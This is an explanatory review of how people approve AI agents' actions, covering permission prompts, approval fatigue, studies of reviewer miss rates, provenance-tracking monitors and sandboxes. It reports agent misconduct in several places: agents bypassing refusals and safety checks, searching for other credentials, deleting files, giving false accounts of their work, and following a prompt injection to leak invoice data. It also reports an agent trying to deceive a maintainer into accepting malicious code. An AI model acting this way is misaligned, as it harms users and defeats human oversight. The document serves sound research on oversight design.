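Three of the six let the agent edit anything in the project without asking. Most software projects use version control, which limits the risk by keeping earlier versions of each file. But it protects only work already saved to it, and some agents have discarded changes before the user saved them there.

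Agents that act on websites needed a different kind of approval step, because a sent email can't be undone the way an edit can. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, controlled a web browser and asked for confirmation before steps with real consequences, such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as email, it used a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it actively. It declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Watch mode resembles the two-person rule for nuclear maintenance, which requires a second person who could recognize a wrong step, but software can check only that the user is present.

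OpenAI later moved this kind of browsing into ChatGPT's "agent mode". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested agent mode in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, or to approve or deny what it did there. It could open Gmail in that browser without permission, although ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail outside it. They could test only a limited number of tasks, so agent mode may still ask for approval before some actions they didn't try.

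They tested four other products, and all of them asked for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Claude's chatbot had a setting named "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking while that setting was on. The browser's records showed that the software had marked this call as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked every time.

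Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. Applications should also ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the data a tool will receive, so that nobody accidentally sends out private information. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), gave the same advice about a human in the loop.

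In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol uses "MUST" for several other protections, such as limiting how often an agent can call a tool, but it only recommends approval and doesn't prescribe a way of asking for it. One requirement that helps reviewers is that an application must distrust a tool's description of its own behavior unless the tool comes from a trusted source, since a malicious tool could describe itself as harmless.

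The 2026 version has a new mechanism for tools that need confirmation partway through a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A user may therefore approve a call and then get a second question about the same action.

### Why agent prompts are harder to review

Agent prompts look much like the ones in Windows Vista, but there are far more of them. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that when using agents, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. At a hypothetical and fairly modest rate of one prompt every five minutes, they would see 240 prompts a week. In the field experiment on phone permission warnings, people's obedience to the warnings fell substantially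 within three weeks.

The agent also chooses the action, whereas most people who answered User Account Control prompts were judging an action they had chosen themselves. The reviewer often hasn't read the project files and error messages that the agent has read.

The approval prompt usually shows a command and not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent building a program that includes a malicious component from the internet. The build can read the user's login keys, but the prompt shows the same short command as for a harmless build. User Account Control prompts had the same weakness, but people install programs only occasionally, while a coding agent may build one many times a day.

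Longer commands are no better. In another example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense script and offers to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. Accepting creates a standing rule, a permission decision made in advance for a whole class of actions. A user who accepts in order to change one word also allows the agent to use "sed -i" again without asking.

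Finally, a refusal may not stop an agent. When a user cancels an installation, the program isn't installed, but when a user refuses an agent's tool call, the model receives the refusal as one more result and looks for another way to reach the goal. Often the user wants this. But a developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging, after which Codex stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

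Salerno and colleagues think the trouble is partly that "deny" has two meanings. A user who denies access to a password file may mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Most prompts have one button for both. At Uber, the attacker kept repeating a request that the contractor had refused. An agent can instead change its request, possibly into one that the harness allows without approval.

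### The invoice that looked harmless

In all these cases, a clearer description of the action might help the reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where even a perfect description isn't enough.

A user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing an attacker's instructions. This is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it will read. The agent follows the instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Some steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

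The reviewer sees a tool the agent is allowed to use, a recipient the user has approved and an ordinary file name. All of this is accurate, but the email is still forbidden because the file contains data the user had said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which a reviewer can recognize from the request alone. Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help with a cumulative failure. Opening the attachment would help in this case, but a reviewer who checks every file is doing much of the agent's work.

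To catch the problem from the record, a reviewer needs to connect the user's original restriction, the earlier copying and the pending email. Software can keep track of the copying. In the system that Hossain and colleagues propose, every new file inherits the history of whatever the agent used to make it:

history of new file ⊇ history of input 1 ∪ history of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ⊇ means the new file's history includes at least everything on the right. So report.csv keeps a record that it came from raw invoice rows, even if the agent renames it or copies it again.

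But a file with only the totals would have the same ancestry record, since the agent has to read the rows to add them up. Ancestry shows which files need a closer look, and the system must then work out whether the agent summed the rows or copied them. If its records are incomplete, the system reports the answer as unknown so that a reviewer doesn't mistake missing evidence for a clean result.

The idea that permission can depend on what has already happened is old. Nash and Poland described a "dynamic" policy of this kind for payment clerks. Their policy had to separate only two steps, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps between reading a file and sending one.

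### Four sources of a dangerous request

The invoice example involves an attacker, but an agent might have attached the raw rows just because an auditor would find them useful. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The first is overeager behavior. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but it overreaches, taking a step that the user's task didn't authorize and the user wouldn't have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other credentials to use. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, so the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check.

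In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. A user at Anthropic told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

Overeagerness and misinterpreted instructions can be hard to tell apart. In a third incident, an agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness but also says the agent misinterpreted its instructions.

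The third source is prompt injection, and the last is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it didn't currently see misalignment in practice, although it evaluates every model for it before release. None of the incidents it describes from the log involves an attacker or a misaligned model. That may be because Anthropic's engineers work mostly with their own code, whereas an agent that reads strangers' emails has more chances to encounter a hidden instruction.

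Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. For a human reviewer, the source also affects how far to trust the agent's explanation. An overeager agent may describe its action accurately. A mistaken one may be confidently wrong about whose job it is deleting, and one under an attacker's influence may repeat the attacker's story. The reviewer usually can't tell from the prompt which case applies, which is a good reason to judge the action and give the explanation little weight.

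### What the 93% figure measures

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and it presented this figure as a sign that manual approval protects less than it seems to. It gave the figure when explaining auto mode, in which another AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

Like any approval rate, the figure doesn't show what share of harmful requests users approved. The 7% of requests that users refused could include all of the harmful ones or none. If more than 7% of all requests were harmful, users must have approved some of them, but Anthropic didn't publish the share that was harmful.

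Refusals are also hard to interpret, because someone may refuse a safe command if they would rather solve the problem another way. The figure covers only the prompts that people saw. Claude Code allows many harmless actions without a prompt, users can add their own standing rules, and some users switch the prompts off.

Users approved about 93 of every 100 prompts, so those interruptions did not change what the agent did. Microsoft saw similar approval rates in Windows Vista and responded by showing fewer prompts.

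### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from start to stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

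That is plausible, but part of the increase follows from the switch itself. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident to begin with, so the difference between them and newcomers doesn't show that individuals changed over time.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but most of the listed reasons concern the quality or speed of the work.

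An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is fine for a bad edit but too late for an email already sent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its public API, the service other companies use to build agents on its models, are irreversible. If that is right, a late correction would usually be enough, and requiring approval only for irreversible actions would pause about one action in 125. But Claude made these classifications too, from individual tool calls, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers' systems did with those calls.

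On the same service, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These stops depend on the model recognizing its own uncertainty, so they should help least with honest mistakes that the agent is sure about.

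### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

Some of the harm was severe. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but that symbol also stands for the user's home folder, and the agent deleted the folder instead. Among the reports of harm or attacks where the outcome is known, 40% involved losses that the user couldn't fully recover. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

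User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, nobody reviewed the actions because the user had set them to be approved automatically, for instance by turning on "YOLO mode", which allows everything without asking. The total is therefore weak evidence that people review badly. In 31 of the 105, the prompt lacked the information needed for an informed decision. At least six reports fall in both groups, so an uninformative prompt was the only problem with the review in at most 25.

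Zhong and colleagues argue that a flood of uninformative prompts drives people to turn them off. The reports fit this explanation but can't measure how often it happens, because people don't file reports about bad commands they refused or weeks when automatic approval worked perfectly. The reports also don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous. It featured in 28% of them, and Anthropic found it in use in 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 agents and some reports probably don't mention the approval setting. Settling the question would require data on how often agents cause harm per session with and without prompts.

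Review was also only one of several causes, and a report could have more than one. Model errors were among the causes in 168 reports, and harness failures in 218. In 77 reports, the rules on the harness's built-in tools didn't cover the shell, so an agent could use the shell to do something those rules would have stopped, and a reviewer had no chance to refuse it.

### What developers say they do

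Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they look at only part of a request, such as the file name. Later in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true level of care is probably lower.

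However, about three-quarters of them said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they really behave this way, they could miss a much smaller share of obviously dangerous requests than of routine-looking ones like the invoice email.

Of the respondents, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Permission to read a whole folder can conflict with that limit if the folder contains a password file, and once an agent has sent a password to someone else, restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

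An agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a workspace containing several projects and asked it to change one of them, but it changed others too. The interviewee had allowed access to all of those files, so no approval gate based on location would have stopped it.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and didn't read anything. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals. A user who has clicked "Allow" two hundred times may trust the agent or may have been in a hurry, and the software would record the same approvals in both cases.

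## How well people review what agents ask to do

Approval rates don't measure how much harm reviewers let through. In 2026 several research groups measured this by planting harmful problems in an agent's requests or finished work and counting how many the reviewers caught.

### What a better prompt is worth

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

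The conventional prompt briefly described the action. The second screen added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant ones. Just above the buttons, it displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the reviewer could open the events behind that statement.

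| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked account | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

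The first two columns of figures are the miss rate and the false refusal rate. With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the harmful requests.

That figure may understate how well people review their own agents. The conventional prompt didn't show the user's restriction, but a person who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may still remember it. The figure probably applies better to a colleague who approves requests on the user's behalf.

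Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The miss rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and it fell another 8.3 points when the screen linked those facts together. Linking the facts is the more interesting step for designers because it gives reviewers nothing extra to read, but its effect is less certain.

The 120 decisions aren't independent, because they came from 20 people who judged six harmful requests each. A few unusually careful people in one group could shift its total a lot. The same scenarios also came up repeatedly. After allowing for both, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking the facts lowered the miss rate by 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval running from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Linking probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. The researchers hadn't registered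 their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

The linked account also didn't help reviewers catch more of the requests that were harmful because of a dependency across several steps, where it should help most. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. They decided about five seconds faster with the linked account, which is some reason to prefer it even if they catch nothing extra.

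### The cost of catching one harmful action

In practice, usually fewer than half of the requests people review are harmful. Suppose a company's staff review 10 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, make mistakes at the rates in the study, and take the median time over each request.

With the conventional prompt, reviewers spend 16.3 seconds on each of the 10,000 requests, or about 45 hours in total. They catch 4.5 of the 10 harmful requests (45%) and refuse 8.3% of the harmless ones. With the linked account, they spend about 92 hours and catch 7.6 of the 10.

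| | Conventional prompt | Linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 45.3 hours | 92.2 hours |
| Harmful actions caught | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 830 | about 1,415 |
| Review hours per harmful action caught | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Harmless requests refused per harmful action caught | 185 | 187 |

In the study, where half the requests were harmful, the same calculation gives 72 seconds of review for each harmful request caught with the conventional prompt and 88 seconds with the linked account. These times are shorter than the earlier ones only because harmful requests were more common in the study, so reviewers had far fewer harmless requests to get through before reaching a harmful one.

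Switching to the linked account, the better screen, stops about three more harmful actions, each at the expense of about 15 more hours of review and 189 more refused harmless requests. These figures are more useful than the average burden per harmful action stopped, which is slightly higher with the linked account. As in Herley's arithmetic, whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm each additional catch prevents.

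These figures probably underestimate the hours. A median ignores how long the slowest decisions took, so the average was likely higher. More importantly, the low-prevalence effect would probably raise the miss rate. If the miss rate with the linked account doubled to 48%, each catch would take about 18 hours instead of 12. People would presumably also decide faster and refuse fewer harmless requests, since refusing one in seven would get in the way of their work. That would save time but let more harm through. Hossain and colleagues didn't vary the share of harmful requests, and they recommend that future studies do so.

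### When the summary is wrong

Every linked account in the experiment was correct. In a real product, software would have to write these accounts, and its mistakes would mislead reviewers who relied on them.

Hossain and colleagues tested their version of this software, the monitor, without any reviewers. It records what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's description. In 120 scripted moments when an agent was about to break the user's restriction, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and marked six as unknown. In 120 harmless moments, it raised five false alarms and marked two as unknown.

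They then let the monitor block actions by itself, including any it couldn't judge. For agents running on two small open-weight models, the number of test runs in which a harmful action went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent finished four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The reduction in harmful actions was much larger than any of the approval screens achieved, though the comparison is loose because the cases were different.

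The monitor also performs worse without the full record. When the researchers hid part of it, the detection rate for violations that depend on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. The monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, so the agent finished only 77% of its harmless tasks.

A summary that rests on the agent's own account is riskier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In an early session, one participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

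The researchers later designed a display that listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company used this display and the ordinary record of the agent's steps to judge whether the agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, whether or not it had met it.

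When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the old display to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

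People's average confidence in the wrong answers they had accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With 11 judgments for each display, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Still, a display that makes people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors is a poor safeguard, and a product team that measured only speed and satisfaction would have counted it a success. Many participants redid the task in their own browsers, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't bother to do this in everyday life.

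### Approving what nobody asked for

The reviewers in these studies were looking for errors and broken restrictions. Overreach is harder to judge, because a user may be glad of something they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

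One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a person was asked |
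|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model screening | 44 | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

In the middle row, the model sent all seven overreach actions to a person for review, along with three necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the overreach, which accounts for all the overreach that got through. If the software had blocked everything the model sent for review, it would have stopped all of the overreach in this test, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

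The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but most left the decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

This is partly because the categories were broad. A single rule about spending money had to cover both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they hadn't mentioned, so a firm yes or no would sometimes be wrong. Participants had judged two examples from each category before writing their rules. In 66 cases they gave the two examples different answers, and in 53 of those cases they then wrote an "ask" rule.

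But people also chose "ask" for access to private information, where "never" would have been the better setting. Every attempt that day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that every attempt would be overreach, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Yan suggests that "ask" also looks like a cautious middle option when it sits between "allow" and "never".

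How cautious an "ask" rule is depends on how people respond to it. People approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that "ask" rules sent them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so people had approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out in this group.

It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules were so much more willing to approve requests. Part of the gap comes from who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its requests. That can't explain all of it, because "never" rules blocked those actions, and the group still blocked less overreach in total than the people who reviewed every action. Participants may have felt that their rules had already filtered out the dangerous requests, but Yan's experiment can't test that. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others, but the gap was at least as large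 among the people in the original random assignment.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everybody let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, including 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action. The call was overreach by Yan's definition, but a user might be happy with it. Excluding the call, those 34 people approved 32% of the overreach. About a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it read private messages. Both were imaginary, and people might have guarded their own more closely. So the 40% measures how often people agree to things they didn't ask for when agreeing has no real consequences, which isn't strictly a miss rate.

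Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least.

### Checking without finding the fault

People also approve agents' finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code. Before handing it over, participants had to run a set of automatic checks, and they could also read, edit and run the code or question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the checks caught in two others, and had a fault that the checks missed in the last two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

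Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one further check of their own rather than simply clicking through. But even a careful person could miss the fault in one task, where the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds but ignored the refunds. Asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a canceled charge would be reasonable but wouldn't reveal the fault, because the code handled canceled charges correctly. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal it, since the balance should be zero.

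Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got:

1. In 40 cases, they checked something specific to the task, whereas in 23 they only did general checks such as rerunning the example they had been given.
2. In 35 of those 40 cases, their check produced evidence that could reveal the fault.
3. In 30 of them, they recognized what the evidence meant. In the other five they had the proof on the screen and didn't see it.
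4. In 26, they fixed the fault. They fixed two more faults by other routes.

Participants failed most often at the first step, which was thinking of the right thing to test. A reviewer at an approval prompt is usually worse off than these participants, because the prompt offers only some text and two buttons, with no way to try the action first.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the fault after finding it, so the difference is weaker evidence for slow, careful review than it looks.

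Programming skill helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The Air Force drew the same lesson for its two-person teams, that the second person has to be able to recognize a wrong step. Companies that sell coding agents to people who can't program have customers who may lack this ability.

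### Alerts and visible failures

If people don't check the right things on their own, a product could tell them when to look harder. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this on 303 people. Each participant worked through three tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, choosing a job candidate, one résumé contained a hidden instruction that changed the agent's ranking. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

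With only a notice at the start of the session, people reported something odd 8.6% of the time and correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time. With a small reminder beside every answer, they reported something odd 20.0% of the time. Even an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious, and that they had to acknowledge before going on, raised this rate to only 25.0%.

The alert worked much better where people could easily check whether it was right. For answers from a web search, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings, where checking meant comparing prices and timetables, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack said they had trusted the system more because they took the warnings as a sign of careful design.

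Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure how often people would have reported something odd about an honest agent. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it is hard to tell how precise the percentages are. Participants did not have to approve anything. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed that something was wrong, which a reviewer has to do before refusing.

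They also report that technical experts noticed less than other people (6.8% versus 9.6% with the opening notice). The gap is too small to conclude much from, but it suggests that the advantage Dissanayake and colleagues found for skilled programmers may not extend to attacks hidden in the agent's sources, where the final result can look competent.

Seeing a failure alerts people more than a warning does, but the effect may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it is confirmed, a reviewer who has just caught an agent's mistake will be alert for the next request but not for the one after that.

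The effect of feedback may last longer, though most approval gates don't give reviewers any. Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before that and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because there was no group without feedback.

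### When to ask

In all of these studies, the researchers decided when people would review the agent's work. Reviewing every step wears people out, but if they review only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five steps without an error and a 35% chance of completing ten.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this into a calculation. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues put a time on each of these stages. If the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j, the expected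 time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [d(m) + r(m) + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that all the steps from i to j are right, which is the product of their individual chances. V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The sum covers the cases where a step is wrong. For each step m between i and j, F(m) is the chance that the first error happened there, d(m) is the time needed to find and correct it, and r(m) is the time the agent needs to redo the work from step m to step j. A program works backward from the last step, picking at each point the next check that gives the lowest total.

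The resulting schedule is sensible, with frequent checks for steps that are unreliable or take a long time to redo, and longer gaps between checks when the agent is reliable.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with scheduled checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 people preferred them. The study didn't compare the schedule with checking every step, which an early participant had dismissed, saying "I'd rather do it myself".

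The calculation is meant to save time, and it can't be applied to security unchanged. It assumes that a check always reveals whether the work so far is right, so once the user confirms a step, everything before it counts as correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, and a mistaken confirmation like that would let the agent continue with the error marked as safe. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a payment or a published message. The check has to come before those actions, however reliable the agent is.

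Many people who use agents may not need a schedule yet. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them from one company, gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could choose whether to watch and could review the results easily afterward.

### A maintainer who refused

Experiments use planted faults and volunteers with little to lose, but in July 2026 a reviewer faced a real attempt to get malicious code approved. *Incident Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how an AI agent tried to insert the code into a public open-source project during a test of its hacking skills. The agent tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving its change, but the maintainer refused.

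The institute had run its test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

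The refusal shows that human approval can stop a capable agent that is actively trying to mislead the reviewer, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. But we can't tell from one refusal how often it would happen again. Even if maintainers caught only one such attempt in four, they would still have had a 25% chance of catching this one.

Another problem with news of successful defenses is that people usually don't hear about the attacks that got through. That is a little less of a problem here, because the institute discovered the incident when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It would probably have found out about the attempt even if the maintainer had accepted the code. Attempts by other agents may still have gone unnoticed if their operators weren't watching.

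The maintainer also had advantages that most people at an approval prompt lack. The code came from a stranger, the maintainer knew the project, and the project would not change unless the maintainer acted. Li and colleagues point out that people are wary of unsolicited messages but tend to trust an agent they have given a job to. A user whose own agent asks to run a command has already decided to rely on that agent.

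There were safeguards besides the maintainer. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built to contain malicious software, where a wrong guess would have done little damage. The institute considers the margin narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

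## Handing routine approvals to sandboxes, standing rules and other models

Since late 2025, companies that sell coding agents have been moving approval decisions away from the user. Operating-system sandboxes handle some of them, and rules the user wrote in advance handle others. Users can also approve an agent's whole plan instead of each step. The largest change came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of the remaining review to a second AI model.

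### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not the command is a good idea, so the agent can run it without asking.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the two parts of Claude Code's sandbox. File isolation lets commands change files only in folders the user has chosen, normally the project folder. Network isolation sends internet traffic through a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits on every program that a command starts. If a build pulls in a malicious component unnoticed, the component runs under the same limits as the build.

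A sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. An agent hijacked by an attacker could send the user's login keys to a stranger if only file access were restricted, or change system files and escape the sandbox if only network access were. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can still read almost everything on the computer by default, so preventing leaks of secrets depends mainly on the network restriction.

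Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though that figure doesn't measure harm. If all the removed prompts were harmless, the remaining ones became more worth reading. For example, if ten of 1,000 prompts were harmful, 160 prompts would remain, and the harmful share would rise from one in 100 to one in 16. That should help with both approval fatigue and the low-prevalence effect.

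But a sandbox permits any action within its limits, good or bad. A sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. If the limits permit sending files to an auditor, those files can hold either summary totals or raw invoice rows.

The protection also depends on how the sandbox is set up. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, the software shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user or an administrator has set it to stop. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would stop by default. Approving a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak out, because the filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent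 write to live data during development work.

It is also worth checking what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, but Claude Code's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run directly on the user's computer. To isolate those too, users have to put the whole agent in an isolated environment. OpenAI's Codex has its sandbox on and network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI makes the sandbox compulsory for its own staff and requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

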